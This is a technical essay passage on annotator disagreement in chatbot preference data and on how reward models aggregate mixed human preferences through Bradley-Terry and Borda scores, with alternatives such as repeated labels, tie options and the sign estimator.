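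Ghafouri and colleagues agree that this is often the right interpretation of a constructed preference. Suppose a person values both detail and brevity, and chooses the more detailed answer three times out of four. The 75% then reflects how they weigh two qualities that should matter in a chatbot's answers. It is a sensible training target as long as the occasions in the data resemble those on which people will use the chatbot.

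Suppose an annotator always picks answer A under one wording of a question and picks it half the time under another. If the two wordings are equally common, the annotator picks A 75% of the time overall. A developer who used only the first wording would record 100%, and one who used only the second would record 50%. The 75% depends on the mix of wordings, which has nothing to do with how good the answers are.

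The model can't distinguish an annotator who has no opinion (a non-attitude) and chooses at random from one who has thought carefully and finds the answers equally good, because both have a score difference of zero. An annotator with no opinion who always picks the longer answer will appear to have a strong, perfectly stable preference.

### Why a lean doesn't average out

Random errors affect the recorded share less as a developer collects more labels, because mistakes in one direction offset mistakes in the other. But if errors shift the share by an average of d, collecting more labels makes it converge to p* + d instead of p*.

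The effect of position bias depends on how the task places the answers. Suppose 60% of people prefer answer y, but a fifth of choices depend only on position and always go to the answer on the right. If y appears on each side equally often, its recorded share is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.58, so the bias shrinks the majority slightly but doesn't reverse it. If y always appears on the left, its share is 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48. The less popular answer then gets the recorded majority, and asking more people doesn't correct this.

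*A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) reports the same shrinkage in language models acting as judges. When every pair was shown in both orders, position bias lowered one model's preference for its own product descriptions from 0.83 to 0.63.

Ghafouri and colleagues judged three of the seven matched pairs in PluriHarms to be the same request in different words. Across these pairs, 16.7% of the paired ratings differed by more than 30 points and another 12.5% by 16 to 30.

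| Request | People | Ratings more than 30 points apart | Average for first wording | Average for second wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Education of Goldman Sachs executives | 100 | 5.0% | 6.2 | 6.2 |
| Finding security flaws in an app | 90 | 22.2% | 48.2 | 49.3 |
| Overriding a reactor's safety systems | 91 | 24.2% | 79.6 | 64.7 |

Large individual differences were about equally common for the app and the reactor. They nearly cancelled out for the app, where the averages differed by 1.1 points, but left a gap of 14.9 points for the reactor. Chance is unlikely to explain the reactor gap, because even if individual differences had a standard deviation of 40 points, the average over 91 people would have a standard error of only about 4. A developer therefore can't use how often people contradict themselves to judge whether the average is biased.

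The reactor result still depends on the two prompts meaning the same thing. One is about ignoring alarms and the other is about suppressing automatic shutdown, and some people may reasonably see a difference. A single researcher decided which pairs were equivalent.

Ghafouri and colleagues also argue that inconsistent annotators tend to judge more permissively. To measure consistency, they grouped prompts by theme, such as privacy or harm to children, and compared the variance of each person's ratings within a theme with the variance of random sets of that person's ratings. The more consistent half of the annotators rated prompts 13.2 points more harmful on average. They report that filtering out inconsistent annotators flips the majority harm judgement for 18.6% of prompts.

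That percentage probably overstates the effect of filtering. The study repeatedly drew five annotators per prompt and took the majority. According to the appendix, 17 of the 150 prompts (11.3%) flipped when all five came from the more consistent half of the annotators, and another 11 flipped when all five came from the less consistent half. That percentage seems to combine the two counts, which add up to 28 prompts, or 18.7%. Some close judgements would also flip if the five came from a random half, and the study reports no such baseline.

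The consistency measure has a deeper problem. It uses different prompts on the same theme, ranging from mild to severe, instead of repeating the same question. Someone who rates everything about harm to children near 100 looks consistent, while someone who considers the milder prompts acceptable looks inconsistent. This may explain part of the link between consistency and strictness. If so, excluding the "inconsistent" annotators or giving them less weight could reduce the influence of people with stable but more permissive views. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether such filtering would improve a reward model.

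Wu's experiments suggest that a consistent lean does the most damage on close pairs. Wu reversed 30% of the labels in HH-RLHF, trained reward models on the result and counted how often they picked a different winner from a model trained on the original labels. For the smaller of two model types, the picks differed 20% of the time when Wu reversed labels at random, 23% when Wu reversed the clearest pairs and 40% when Wu reversed the most ambiguous ones. People are most likely to waver on the ambiguous pairs, but wavering wouldn't reverse every label as Wu did. If annotators picked at random on those pairs, the labels would split about evenly, and the reward model would learn to score the answers nearly the same.

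## What a forced choice hides and which extra data reveal it

Suppose 70% of the labels on a pair of answers favour A. The other 30% could come from people who waver, people who firmly prefer B, or people who have no preference but had to pick something. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) show in *What Does Disagreement Mean?* that anonymous forced choices cannot separate these explanations, however many a developer collects. At least in theory, the developer can separate them by also doing both of two things, asking some people the same question twice and letting people decline to choose.

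### Three populations with the same labels

In Saravanan and colleagues' model, a person who reads the pair prefers A (+1), prefers B (−1) or has no strict preference (0). The response can change between occasions, so each person has an average response m, equal to their chance of preferring A minus their chance of preferring B. This average is 1 for someone who always prefers A, 0.4 for someone who prefers A 70% of the time and B 30%, and 0 for someone who never has a preference.

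Three numbers describe the population:

- μ, the average direction of preference, is the mean of m over people.
- τ, the persistent disagreement, is the variance of m between people.
- α is the share of responses with no strict preference.

A forced choice turns every 0 into a vote for A or B. If people with no preference choose evenly, their votes average 0, so the mean recorded label is still μ. That mean is also the share of labels for A minus the share for B, which gives

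P(A wins) = (1 + μ)/2

Since a two-valued label reveals only its mean, unlimited anonymous labels determine μ and nothing else. If 70% of labels favour A, μ is 0.4, and all of these populations fit:

| Population | τ | α | Two different people disagree | One person asked twice disagrees with themselves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wavering: everyone picks A with probability 0.7 | 0 | 0 | 42% | 42% |
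| Split: 70% always pick A, 30% always pick B | 0.84 | 0 | 42% | 0% |
| Indifferent: 40% always pick A, 60% have no preference and flip a coin | 0.24 | 0.6 | 42% | 30% |

To get τ, take the mean of m² and subtract μ², which is 0.16. In the split population m² is 1 for everyone, so τ is 0.84. In the indifferent population m² is 1 for 40% of people and 0 for the rest, so τ is 0.24. (These values are four times the variances that 0-and-1 labels would give, because the labels here run from −1 to +1.)

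Other populations fit too, within limits. Someone who has no preference a fraction a of the time can't have an average response further from 0 than 1 − a. Averaging over people gives |μ| ≤ 1 − α. And since m² is never larger than |m|, the mean of m², which equals μ² + τ, can't exceed 1 − α either. So

0 ≤ α ≤ 1 − |μ| and 0 ≤ τ ≤ 1 − α − μ²

Saravanan and colleagues prove that every combination in this range is possible. With 70% of labels for A, α can be anything from 0 to 0.6, and τ anything from 0 to 0.84 − α. The range shrinks as the labels become more lopsided. If 95% are for A, α is at most 0.1 and τ at most 0.19. If the labels split evenly, the whole population might be indifferent or might consist of two camps that never change their minds.

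No algorithm can reliably tell from the labels alone whether they came from the wavering population or the split one. The labels have the same distribution in both cases, so any procedure answers "split" with the same probability s in both. It is wrong with probability s if the population wavers and 1 − s if it is split, and at least one of those is 50% or more.

### Asking the same person twice

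The last two columns of the table show why repeats help. The product of two labels is 1 if they agree and −1 if they differ, so the chance that they differ is (1 − the average product)/2.

Two different people answer independently, so their average product is μ². One person's two answers have an average product of m² if they are independent given that person, and the mean of m² over people is μ² + τ. Therefore

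D_diff = (1 − μ²)/2

D_same = (1 − μ² − τ)/2

D_diff − D_same = τ/2

where D_diff is how often two people disagree and D_same is how often one person disagrees with themselves. In the example the gap is 0 points for the wavering population, 42 for the split one and 12 for the indifferent one. Doubling it gives τ.

Extreme cases need few repeats. If ten people from the wavering population each answer twice, the chance that none of them contradicts themselves is 0.4%, so ten consistent people would be strong evidence against a wavering population. Intermediate values are harder to estimate. Even with 64 repeats on one pair, the estimate of τ in the wavering or indifferent population has a standard error of roughly 0.12. Saravanan and colleagues' sample-size formula gives about 20,000 repeats per question for 95% confidence that every decision is right across the 360 questions in their main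 simulation. This is a worst-case bound and much smaller samples would usually be enough, but nobody will collect even 64 repeats on every pair in a preference dataset.

Estimating the average τ over many pairs takes far fewer labels than estimating τ for each pair. If two people label each of 1,000 pairs and one of them labels it again later, the resulting 3,000 labels give the average τ with a standard error of at most 0.045, provided that different people label different pairs. The average doesn't show which pairs divide people, but a developer could compare averages across broad types of pair, such as those whose responses differ mainly in length.

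Estimating μ² by averaging a pair's labels and squaring the result gives too large a value on average, because of chance variation in the labels. The estimate of τ is then too small by an average of (1 − μ²)/n, where n is the number of labels. With four labels per pair, the bias in the example is 0.21, so the indifferent population's τ of 0.24 would be estimated as 0.03 on average. Comparing different people's labels directly, as in the gap formula, avoids this bias.

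*Ambiguous Images With Human Judgments for Robust Visual Event Classification* (2022) made this kind of comparison outside chatbot training. Six annotators rescored a random subset of their images after five months. Their new scores correlated at 0.788 with their own earlier ones, compared with about 0.67 between different people. So some of the disagreement between people was stable, but a good part of it came from individuals failing to reproduce their own scores.

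The three-day retest in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* provides only half of the data the formula needs, because participants judged answers to their own queries and no second person labelled the same pair.

Knowing who gave each label is useful even when nobody labels the same item twice. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) splits the variation in labels into parts due to the item, the annotator and the way particular people's interpretations align. In its case study, stable tendencies of individual annotators explained disagreement better than ambiguous items did. Someone who picks the shorter answer in pair after pair clearly tends to favour short answers. But if they pick the longer one once, only a repeat of that pair can show whether they meant to. Having one person rank three answers also links several judgements, which can help to identify types of annotator.

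### Letting people decline to choose

If the form includes a "no preference" option and people use it as intended, the share who choose it is α. The share who choose A is (1 − α + μ)/2 and the share who choose B is (1 − α − μ)/2. The wavering and split populations would still give 70% for A and 30% for B. The indifferent population would give 40% for A, none for B and 60% for no preference.

So the "no preference" option can't distinguish wavering from settled disagreement. Repeated forced choices can, but they can't distinguish wavering from having no preference. If everyone prefers A on 40% of occasions and has no preference on the other 60%, then α is 0.6 and τ is 0, but under a forced choice this population looks exactly like the wavering one, even when people answer twice. A developer needs both kinds of data to determine μ, τ and α. Repeating the question with the "no preference" option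 included would also show whether the same people abstain each time.

Ties seem to account for a lot of disagreement when annotators can report them. In *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026), five annotators compared 120 pairs of model answers, and in 63% of their disagreements one person called a tie while the other picked a winner. When both picked a winner, they agreed well, with an average kappa of 0.68. The study dropped a sixth annotator who agreed less with the others, which probably raised these figures a little. Under a forced choice, annotators who saw a tie would have had to pick a winner, and many of those votes would have looked like opposing preferences.

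The result also exposes a weakness in α. If one person calls a tie where another reports a slight preference, they may feel the same about the answers and differ only in when they use the tie button. Changing the button's wording from "about the same" to "I can't decide" could change α without changing anybody's opinion. Saravanan and colleagues' model assumes that the tie option only reveals a response people already had.

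"No preference" can also mean two different things. An annotator may find two answers equally good, or may find one kinder and the other more accurate and be unable to weigh the two. Saravanan and colleagues show that a single "no preference" button measures only the combined share of these cases, while separate buttons for a tie and for "can't compare" measure each share. Separate buttons work if annotators understand the distinction, which a developer would have to check.

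Collecting ties is of little use if training discards them. The standard DPO loss needs a winner and a loser, so it can't use tied pairs, as *TODO* (2024) points out. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) adds a tie as a third outcome, using the Davidson extension of Bradley–Terry. In this model, the probability of a tie is a fixed multiple of √(P(A) × P(B)), so ties are common when the scores are close and rare when one answer is clearly better. This is often reasonable, but it can't describe the indifferent population, where 60% report a tie even though nobody prefers B.

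### What to do about the disagreement

Saravanan and colleagues turn these measurements into a rule. If α is above a threshold, the developer should ask for clarification, collect richer feedback or delay the decision. If α is low but τ is high, the developer should personalise, because people want different things. If both are low, the remaining variation is noise to average out. With their threshold of 0.15 for both numbers, the developer would average for the wavering population, personalise for the split one and ask for more information about the indifferent one.

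The advice for the indifferent population is poor. Forty per cent of people prefer A and nobody prefers B, so giving everyone A pleases those who care and leaves the others no worse off. Asking people which they prefer would only waste their time. The rule goes wrong because it depends on α but not on which way the remaining people lean. A developer should also check the share who prefer B, since those people would be worse off if everyone got A.

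Personalising can be the wrong response to a high τ, as Saravanan and colleagues partly acknowledge. Annotators may differ only in how they read the instructions, and even when their tastes do differ, a developer can't tell from τ which users share which taste.

Averaging also needs care, because wavering between A and B can reflect a weak preference. A developer who "cleans" the labels until A wins every time would overstate that preference.

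The right response also depends on why a preference is missing. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend excluding non-attitudes or giving them less weight, and redesigning the question when people construct their preferences on the spot. People may have no preference between two polite replies to "Hello", in which case the developer can drop the pair. If people can't choose because the user's request is ambiguous, the chatbot should probably ask the user what they meant.

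### When the assumptions fail

The repeat method requires a person's two answers to be independent once we know who the person is. If people remember their first answer and repeat it, they will look more settled than they are. Suppose half the people in the wavering population do this. The population's rate of self-disagreement falls from 42% to 21%, and the estimate of τ rises from 0 to 0.42. The developer would wrongly conclude that the population has a sizeable lasting disagreement.

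Waiting longer before repeating a question makes annotators less likely to remember their first answer, but it also gives them time to change their minds. A real change of taste over five months would count as wavering, but if both answers came from the same afternoon, a bad mood that lasted all afternoon would count as persistent. "Persistent" therefore only means persistent over the delay that the developer chose.

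Researchers can also disguise the repeat. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), which asked people how similar two answers were, repeated pairs after a substantial delay with the answers in reverse order. It also included pairs of identical answers to check attention. This design is good for similarity ratings, but always reversing the order would distort the estimate of τ for preferences. Suppose the 60% with no preference always pick the answer on the left. They would contradict themselves on every repeat, so D_same would be 60% and the formula would give a τ of −0.36, which is impossible for a variance. Randomizing the order independently for each showing brings D_same back to 30% and gives the correct τ of 0.24.

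The formulas also assume that people with no preference pick A and B equally often. If they don't, the mean recorded label is μ + cα, where c is their chance of picking A minus their chance of picking B. Suppose 30% of people prefer B and 70% have no preference but always pick A because it's longer. Then μ is −0.3, α is 0.7 and c is 1, so 70% of the labels favour A though nobody prefers it.

Asking the same people again would make this mistake more convincing. Nobody in this population contradicts themselves, so the estimated τ is 0.84, exactly as in the split population, although the true value is 0.21. Randomising the order doesn't help, because people are responding to length, not position. A "no preference" option would identify the indifferent people, provided that they use it. Without knowing how indifferent people choose, a developer who sees 70% of labels for A can conclude only that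 μ lies between −0.3 and 0.7, so annotators may prefer B on average even though most labels favour A.

Saravanan and colleagues tested their method only on simulated labels. They created 120 questions with low τ and α, 120 with high τ and 120 with high α, using the same set of μ values for each type. With 512 anonymous labels per question and no other data, decisions were no better than chance. Adding repeats picked out the questions with high τ, adding abstentions picked out those with high α, and only adding both recovered all three types reliably. The simulated annotators satisfied every assumption, so these experiments confirm the algebra but don't test how well real annotators fit those assumptions. The study also trained no reward model, so it doesn't show how much the method would improve a chatbot.

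### What public datasets record

Anyone hoping to test the method on existing preference data will struggle to find a suitable dataset.

| Dataset | Labels on the same pair | What is known about who gave each label | Can people report a tie? |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 1 | Nothing | No |
| PRISM | 1 | The individual participant | Only by giving equal scores |
| MultiPref | 4 | Crowdworker or expert | Yes |
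| HelpSteer2 | 3 to 5 | Individual scores, but no identities | Only by giving equal scores |
| MT-Bench | Varies | Benchmark author or recruited expert | Yes |

None of the five datasets appears to include planned repeats. MultiPref comes closest to what Saravanan and colleagues ask for, since its ties give an estimate of α and its four labels show how often different people disagree. But it can't separate lasting disagreement between people from individuals wavering in their own answers. PRISM links many ratings to each participant, but Jha couldn't use it to compare annotator pools because no two people rated the same conversation.

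Jha also ruled out HelpSteer2, describing it as aggregated scores without annotator identities, which is accurate for the original release. The individual scores that Zhang and colleagues used let researchers compare people on one pair, but not follow one person across pairs. Jha advises future dataset builders to keep each annotator's labels. A random code for each person is enough to link their answers without revealing their name.

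Reading behavior can supply some of the information that a forced choice hides. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) introduces PreferRead, a dataset of how annotators read the prompt and both answers before choosing. Long reading paths and looping between texts were associated with disagreement. The paper suggests treating unusually fast reading as possible carelessness and repeated re-reading as possible low confidence. The suggestion about speed is sensible, but the one about re-reading is less certain, because the paper also links re-reading to agreement, and someone who goes back to check a detail may just be careful.

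### More pairs or more labels per pair

Keeping annotator identities and adding a tie button cost little, but extra labels on the same pair use money that could pay for labels on new pairs. Whether the extra labels are worth buying depends on what the developer wants to learn.

To find out which of two models is better, it usually helps more to label new pairs than to collect extra labels on the same pairs. *Don't Label Twice* (Dorner and Hardt, 2024) proves this for comparing two yes-or-no classifiers when the budget is large enough. If each label is right 70% of the time, a majority vote of three is right 78.4% of the time, which makes the expected gap between the classifiers 1.42 times as large. Spending the same money on three times as many items, with one label each, improves the signal-to-noise ratio by √3, or 1.73. Dorner and Hardt also checked nearly five billion combinations of settings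 numerically, and one label per item consistently came out best. The exceptions are unusual, such as labelling errors that systematically favour the worse classifier, or items that are expensive to obtain.

*Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) found the same pattern in real ratings. Rating each document once gave more stable rankings than rating half as many documents twice.

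Dorner and Hardt's result assumes that the correct label is whatever most of the crowd would say, so a minority's sincere preference counts as an error. The answer changes when the developer wants to know how opinion divides. In *Forest vs Tree*, Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025) fitted a simulator to five datasets on topics such as toxic comments and the safety of chatbot conversations, then compared ways of dividing between 100 and 50,000 labels among items and raters. For every dataset, at least one measure gave a reliable comparison of two models with 1,000 labels or fewer, and the design that needed the fewest labels almost always used more than ten raters per item. Measures that compare the full spread of answers gained the most from extra raters.

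The two results are compatible because they answer different questions, though neither is about repeats.

The evidence on the value of relabelling for training is mixed. Bertram, Fürnkranz and Müller (2022), in *Quantity vs Quality*, added noise to the labels of MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and found that relabelling old examples became more valuable as the noise increased. But Dorner and Hardt cite work on fine-tuning language models that found the opposite with realistic noise. The MNIST results also may not carry over to reward models, because handwritten digits have correct labels and many preference pairs don't.

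A compromise is to give most pairs one label and a few pairs several. *Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting* (2026) measured how much each extra label helps to predict the rest of a panel's answers in three datasets about emotion in conversation. The first extra label helped about three times as much as the second. When the goal was to cover many items, spreading the budget evenly worked better than concentrating it in all 15 settings, and the difference was significant in 14. A developer who can afford 30,000 preference labels could therefore collect 27,000 single labels from as many people as possible and use the other 3,000 for the 1,000 pairs that get a second person and a repeat.

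*Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings* (2026) proposes predicting which items will divide people and assigning more annotators to them. Its predictions correlated only moderately with the real variation, and its models often underestimated disagreement on the items with the most strongly opposed ratings. If a developer used such predictions to choose every pair that gets several labels, some of the most divisive pairs would get only one label and look settled. Choosing at least some of the pairs at random would catch some of these and show how often the predictions are wrong.

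## What a single reward score learns from a mixed population

A standard reward model gives each answer one score, however much the annotators disagreed about it. The loss function determines how training combines their preferences. Broadly, answers that often win comparisons get high scores, and how strongly people feel about them matters much less.

### Why mixing breaks the Bradley–Terry model

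Suppose every annotator follows the Bradley–Terry model exactly. Half of them score three answers a, b and c at 4, 2 and 0. The other half score all three equally, so they pick at random. The first group picks a over b with probability σ(2) = 0.88, so a randomly chosen annotator picks a over b with probability (0.88 + 0.50)/2 = 0.69. For a over c, the probability is (0.98 + 0.50)/2 = 0.74.

Under Bradley–Terry, the log-odds of a pair, ln(p/(1 − p)), equal the difference between its two scores. The log-odds for a over b and for b over c must therefore add up to the log-odds for a over c. In this population they don't:

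| Pair | Preference probability | Log-odds | Probability under the best Bradley–Terry fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| a over b | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.65 |
| b over c | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.65 |
| a over c | 0.74 | 1.05 | 0.78 |

The first two log-odds add up to 1.60, which would require 83% of people to pick a over c. That can't happen, because the indifferent half keeps every preference probability below 75%.

The last column assumes the dataset compares all three pairs equally often. Pukdee and colleagues proved that the closest fit depends on how often each pair appears. If annotators compared only a with b and b with c, the model would fit both pairs perfectly and predict 83% for a over c, a pair nobody had labelled. If 90% of the comparisons were between a and c, with the rest split between the other two pairs, the prediction for a over b would drop to 63%.

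Collecting more labels doesn't remove this error. Pukdee and colleagues created synthetic preferences that followed Bradley–Terry and an altered version that didn't, keeping the closest Bradley–Terry scores the same. They trained on both versions, increasing the number of comparisons from 128 to 131,072. The average error in the predicted probabilities fell from 6.9 to 2.8 percentage points where Bradley–Terry held, but only from 10.2 to 6.6 where it didn't.

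According to the same paper, Bradley–Terry is appropriate if the winning and losing answers to a prompt are statistically independent, meaning that you can't infer anything about the loser from the winner. Mixing groups of annotators tends to break this independence. For example, if the winner is long, the label probably came from someone who likes long answers, which makes a short loser more likely. Some developers create training pairs by editing a bad answer into a good one, which also breaks independence.

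In the example with a, b and c, the fitted scores are wrong but still in the right order. When people's tastes conflict, the order can also be wrong.

### Why the ranking follows the Borda score

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a label but isn't given to the reward model, such as the annotator's identity or the instructions they followed. They prove that if a dataset compares every pair of answers equally often, the reward model ranks the answers by their Borda score, which is the average probability that an answer is preferred to the other answers. The theorem assumes unlimited data and a model that can give each answer any score.

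The proof is short. At the minimum of the loss, its derivative with respect to each score is zero. For an answer y (leaving out the prompt to simplify the notation), this gives

Σ σ(r(y) − r(y')) = Σ p*(y ≻ y')

where both sums run over the other answers y'. The left side is the number of wins the model predicts for y if it meets every other answer once, and the right side is the number it really gets on average. Now add ½ to both sides, as if y had also tied with itself. The left side becomes W(r(y)), where W(t) is the sum of σ(t − r(y')) over all the answers, including y. W is the same function for every answer and it increases with t. So an answer with more wins must have a higher score.

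A counterexample from the same paper shows what can go wrong. The labels "bold", "safe" and "dull" are added here for clarity.

| | Bold answer | Safe answer | Dull answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value to 60% of people | 10 | 3 | 2 |
| Value to 30% of people | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Value to 10% of people | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Average utility | 6.0 | 2.8 | 2.0 |
| Borda score | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.25 |

An answer's average utility is the mean of how much each person in the population values it. The bold answer has by far the highest average utility, and 60% of people prefer it to each of the others. But the safe answer has a higher Borda score because 90% of people prefer it to the dull one. The fitted reward model would predict that 54% of people prefer the safe answer to the bold one, although 60% of the labels on that pair favored the bold one.

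The safe answer scores higher than the bold one only because the dataset includes the dull one. If the dataset compares bold with safe more than 1.5 times as often as it compares each of the other two pairs, the bold answer scores higher instead. A developer who changes how pairs are sampled may therefore change which answer the policy learns to give, even though nobody's preferences have changed.

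Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, use a version of the theorem for pairs whose two answers are sampled independently from the same distribution. The Borda score then gives common opponents more weight than rare ones, so filling a dataset with dull answers raises the scores of answers that reliably beat them. They point out that leaderboards like Arena's, which fit one Bradley–Terry model to votes from people with different tastes, effectively use Borda scores too. If the two answers in a pair aren't sampled independently, the ranking need not follow the Borda score.

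Annotators can also exploit the rule by misreporting their preferences. Suppose a sixth of the people who love the bold answer claimed to prefer the dull answer to the safe one. The safe answer's Borda score would fall to 0.60, level with the bold answer's, and any more false labels would put the bold answer ahead. Siththaranjan and colleagues note that this incentive to misreport is a known weakness of the Borda count as a voting rule.

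The theorem is less informative for the many preference datasets that have only two answers per prompt. With two answers, the one with the higher Borda score is the one that most people prefer. How the model compares answers to different prompts depends on how the neural network generalises, which the theorem doesn't cover.

### The Pell Grant example

If each annotator consistently picks the answer they value more, an answer's Borda score is its average percentile rank across annotators. An annotator who loves an answer and one who only slightly prefers it to the alternatives both rank it first, so they contribute equally to its score.

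Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate the danger with a hypothetical chatbot that advises high-school students on university admissions. The company behind it asks customers whether they want information about the Pell Grant, which is US aid for low-income students. Most customers come from high-income families and prefer other content, so the chatbot learns to leave the grant out. This is slightly more convenient for most students, but low-income students may never learn how they could afford university.

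Suppose 80% of students lose 1 unit of value from seeing the information and 20% gain 20 units. The average utility of including it is 0.2 × 20 − 0.8 × 1 = +3.2, but 80% of labels go against it. Recruiting a more representative group of annotators wouldn't solve this unless low-income students became the majority. Giving the reward model the missing context would help more. If students mention their family's income in the conversation, the model can learn to reward the information when it's useful.

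The researchers also trained a reward model on synthetic data to see whether it followed the theorem. Each alternative was a number between 0 and 1. Below 0.8, everyone valued it at that number. At 0.8 and above, half the people valued it at twice the number and the other half at zero, which leaves the average unchanged. An alternative at 0.9 then has an average utility of 0.9, but people prefer it to a random alternative only half the time, so it has the same Borda score as an alternative at 0.4. The learned scores closely matched the Borda scores and diverged from average utility.

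### When comparisons can reveal average utility

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the learned ranking matches the ranking by average utility if deviations for different answers are independent and identically distributed, and a mild technical condition holds. A deviation is the difference between a person's value for an answer and the population's average value for it.

Random wavering could satisfy this condition, but lasting tastes usually don't. Someone who dislikes long answers will value most long answers below average, so their deviations aren't independent. Some answers also divide people more than others, and the Pell Grant information creates much larger deviations than a tip about proofreading an essay would. The condition is sufficient rather than necessary, so the rankings may still agree when it fails, but a developer can't rely on that agreement.

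No algorithm can recover the average-utility ranking in every case. The proof uses two populations that compare answers a and b, where everyone values a at 0. In the first, half the people value b at 3 and half at −1, so its average utility is +1. In the second, half value b at 1 and half at −3, so its average utility is −1. If people always pick the answer they value more, both populations split evenly between a and b, so an algorithm can't distinguish them even with unlimited labels.

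This proof assumes that people always pick the answer they value more. Under Bradley–Terry, someone who values b at 3 picks it more reliably than someone who values it at 1, so b would win 61% of labels in the first population and 39% in the second. Inconsistent choices therefore reveal something about how strongly people feel, but Gölz and colleagues prove that average utility still isn't identifiable if each person gives only one comparison, even when every individual follows Bradley–Terry exactly. The probability of picking an answer is a curved function of how much someone values it, so averaging the probabilities isn't the same as averaging the values.

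Preference probabilities can sometimes reveal the groups in a mixed population. Suppose the population consists of exactly two groups, each of which follows Bradley–Terry internally. According to *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026), a review of the statistical theory, the probabilities determine such a mixture when the data cover every pair of at least five answers, apart from some exceptional cases. Five answers form ten pairs, which provide ten probabilities for nine unknowns: four score differences for each group, plus the first group's share of the population. But a developer would have to know that there are only two groups, and few preference datasets compare five answers to one prompt in every combination.

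### How decisive people lose influence

*The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) describes a population in which a majority with a mild preference outvotes a minority with much more at stake. Suppose 70% of people value an option at +1 compared with the alternative, and 30% value it at −10. Its average utility relative to the alternative is 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 10 = −2.3. Under Bradley–Terry, the first group picks the option 73% of the time and the second almost never, so it is chosen in about 0.7 × 0.73 = 51.2% of labels. A single reward score fitted to these labels therefore favors the option by ln(0.512/0.488), or about 0.05, even though its average utility is lower.

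If everyone valued the option at +0.05, the population would produce the same labels. Making the minority's dislike ten times stronger would hardly change the labels, because the minority already rejects the option almost every time.

To see how this works with many answers, suppose each answer has a list of features, such as its length and politeness, and person h values it at the weighted sum of those features. Write θ_h for the person's weights and d for the difference between two answers' features. The person picks the first answer with probability σ(d·θ_h). The reward model has one set of weights θ̂ for everyone, and at the minimum of its loss

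E[σ(d·θ̂) d] = E[σ(d·θ_h) d]

The average on the right runs over people as well as pairs. Aouad and colleagues assume that the feature differences follow a Gaussian distribution with mean zero. A standard result called Stein's lemma then turns an average of the form E[σ(d·θ) d] into Σθ × E[σ'(d·θ)], where Σ is the covariance matrix of d and σ' is the slope of the logistic function. Applying this to both sides and cancelling Σ gives

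θ̂ ∝ E_h[w_h θ_h], with w_h = E_d[σ'(d·θ_h)]

The reward model learns a weighted average of people's tastes. Each person's weight depends on the slope σ'(t) = σ(t)(1 − σ(t)), which is the variance of a Bernoulli label with probability σ(t). This variance is 0.25 for someone who picks an answer half the time and about 0.01 for someone who picks it 99% of the time. People who waver therefore get much more weight than decisive people.

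The paper's claim that the people who feel most strongly are ignored in the limit is too strong. As a person's preferences get stronger, w_h shrinks roughly in inverse proportion, so the product w_h θ_h levels off instead of vanishing. If answers differ in only one feature, with a standard deviation of 1, someone with a weight of 10 on that feature has 1.9 times the influence on θ̂ of someone with a weight of 1. That ratio can't exceed about 1.93, however strong the preference.

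But a person's strong preference about one feature reduces the influence of their other preferences. Someone with weights of 10 for brevity and 1 for politeness has about a fifth of the influence on politeness that they would have if they didn't care about brevity.

This can bias the reward model even when no small group has extreme views. One of the paper's examples has two features, which we can call detail and jokes. Half the people value detail at 2 and jokes at −1, and the other half value detail at 0 and jokes at 1. The average values are therefore 1 for detail and 0 for jokes. But the fitted reward model gives jokes a positive weight, about 23% of the weight on detail. This happens because the first half has stronger preferences overall, so its dislike of jokes counts for less than the second half's liking for them.

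### What the sign estimator fixes

Aouad and colleagues propose a different loss, which they call the sign estimator. With Z = 1 if the annotator picks y and Z = 0 if they pick y', it is

L(r) = −E[(2Z − 1) × sign(r(y) − r(y'))]

This loss depends only on how many labels the model's ranking gets right, not on the size of the gap between scores. If a single ranking agrees with the majority on every pair, it minimises the loss.

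The method assumes that people's tastes are symmetric around the average. For a given pair, let t be the average utility of y minus that of the other answer, and let e_h be person h's deviation from t. The probability that a label favours y is then E[σ(t + e_h)]. If deviations of +e and −e are equally likely, this probability is ½ when t = 0, because σ(e) + σ(−e) = 1. It increases with t, so most labels favour y exactly when y has the higher average utility.

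The population that disagrees about jokes is symmetric in this sense. In every pair, most labels favor the answer with more detail, whatever the jokes. The standard loss still gets the weights wrong because no single set of weights can match all the probabilities, so the fit is a compromise. The sign estimator only requires the weights to pick the majority winner in each pair, and weighting detail alone does that.

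Economists often assume symmetry, for example by modeling varied tastes with a Gaussian distribution, but the assumption isn't always necessary. In the bold, safe and dull example, tastes are far from symmetric, yet the majority prefers the answer with higher average utility in every pair. The sign estimator would therefore correctly rank the bold answer first, while the standard loss ranks the safe one first.

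The new loss is harder to optimise. It's flat almost everywhere, so training has no slope to follow, and finding the exact minimum is intractable in general. In practice, the researchers replace the sign with a smooth curve that gets steeper during training. They can't use the usual convex approximation, because the logistic version would bring back the loss they wanted to replace.

The estimator also learns only the direction of the average weights, not their size. For linear scores, a developer can compensate by adjusting the strength of the KL penalty.

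The method's error shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/3), where n is the number of labels. Halving the error takes eight times as many labels, compared with four times for a method with the usual rate of n^(−1/2). But the usual rate is of little use if the estimate converges to the wrong answer. More general methods, which estimate the whole distribution of tastes, typically converge much more slowly as the number of features grows.

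### Tests with simulated people

Nobody knows the true average utility of chatbot answers for a real population, so Aouad and colleagues simulated a population of 200 "digital twins", personas based on real people's answers to about 500 survey questions. For 43,834 pairs of answers from Anthropic's helpfulness data, they asked GPT-4o-mini how likely each persona was to prefer the first answer. They then fitted a set of 2,880 weights to each persona's probabilities and treated the average set of weights across personas as the truth. Finally, they generated labels from the fitted personas.

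| | Standard loss | Sign estimator |
|---|---|---|
| Angle between the learned and true average weights | 63° | 41° |
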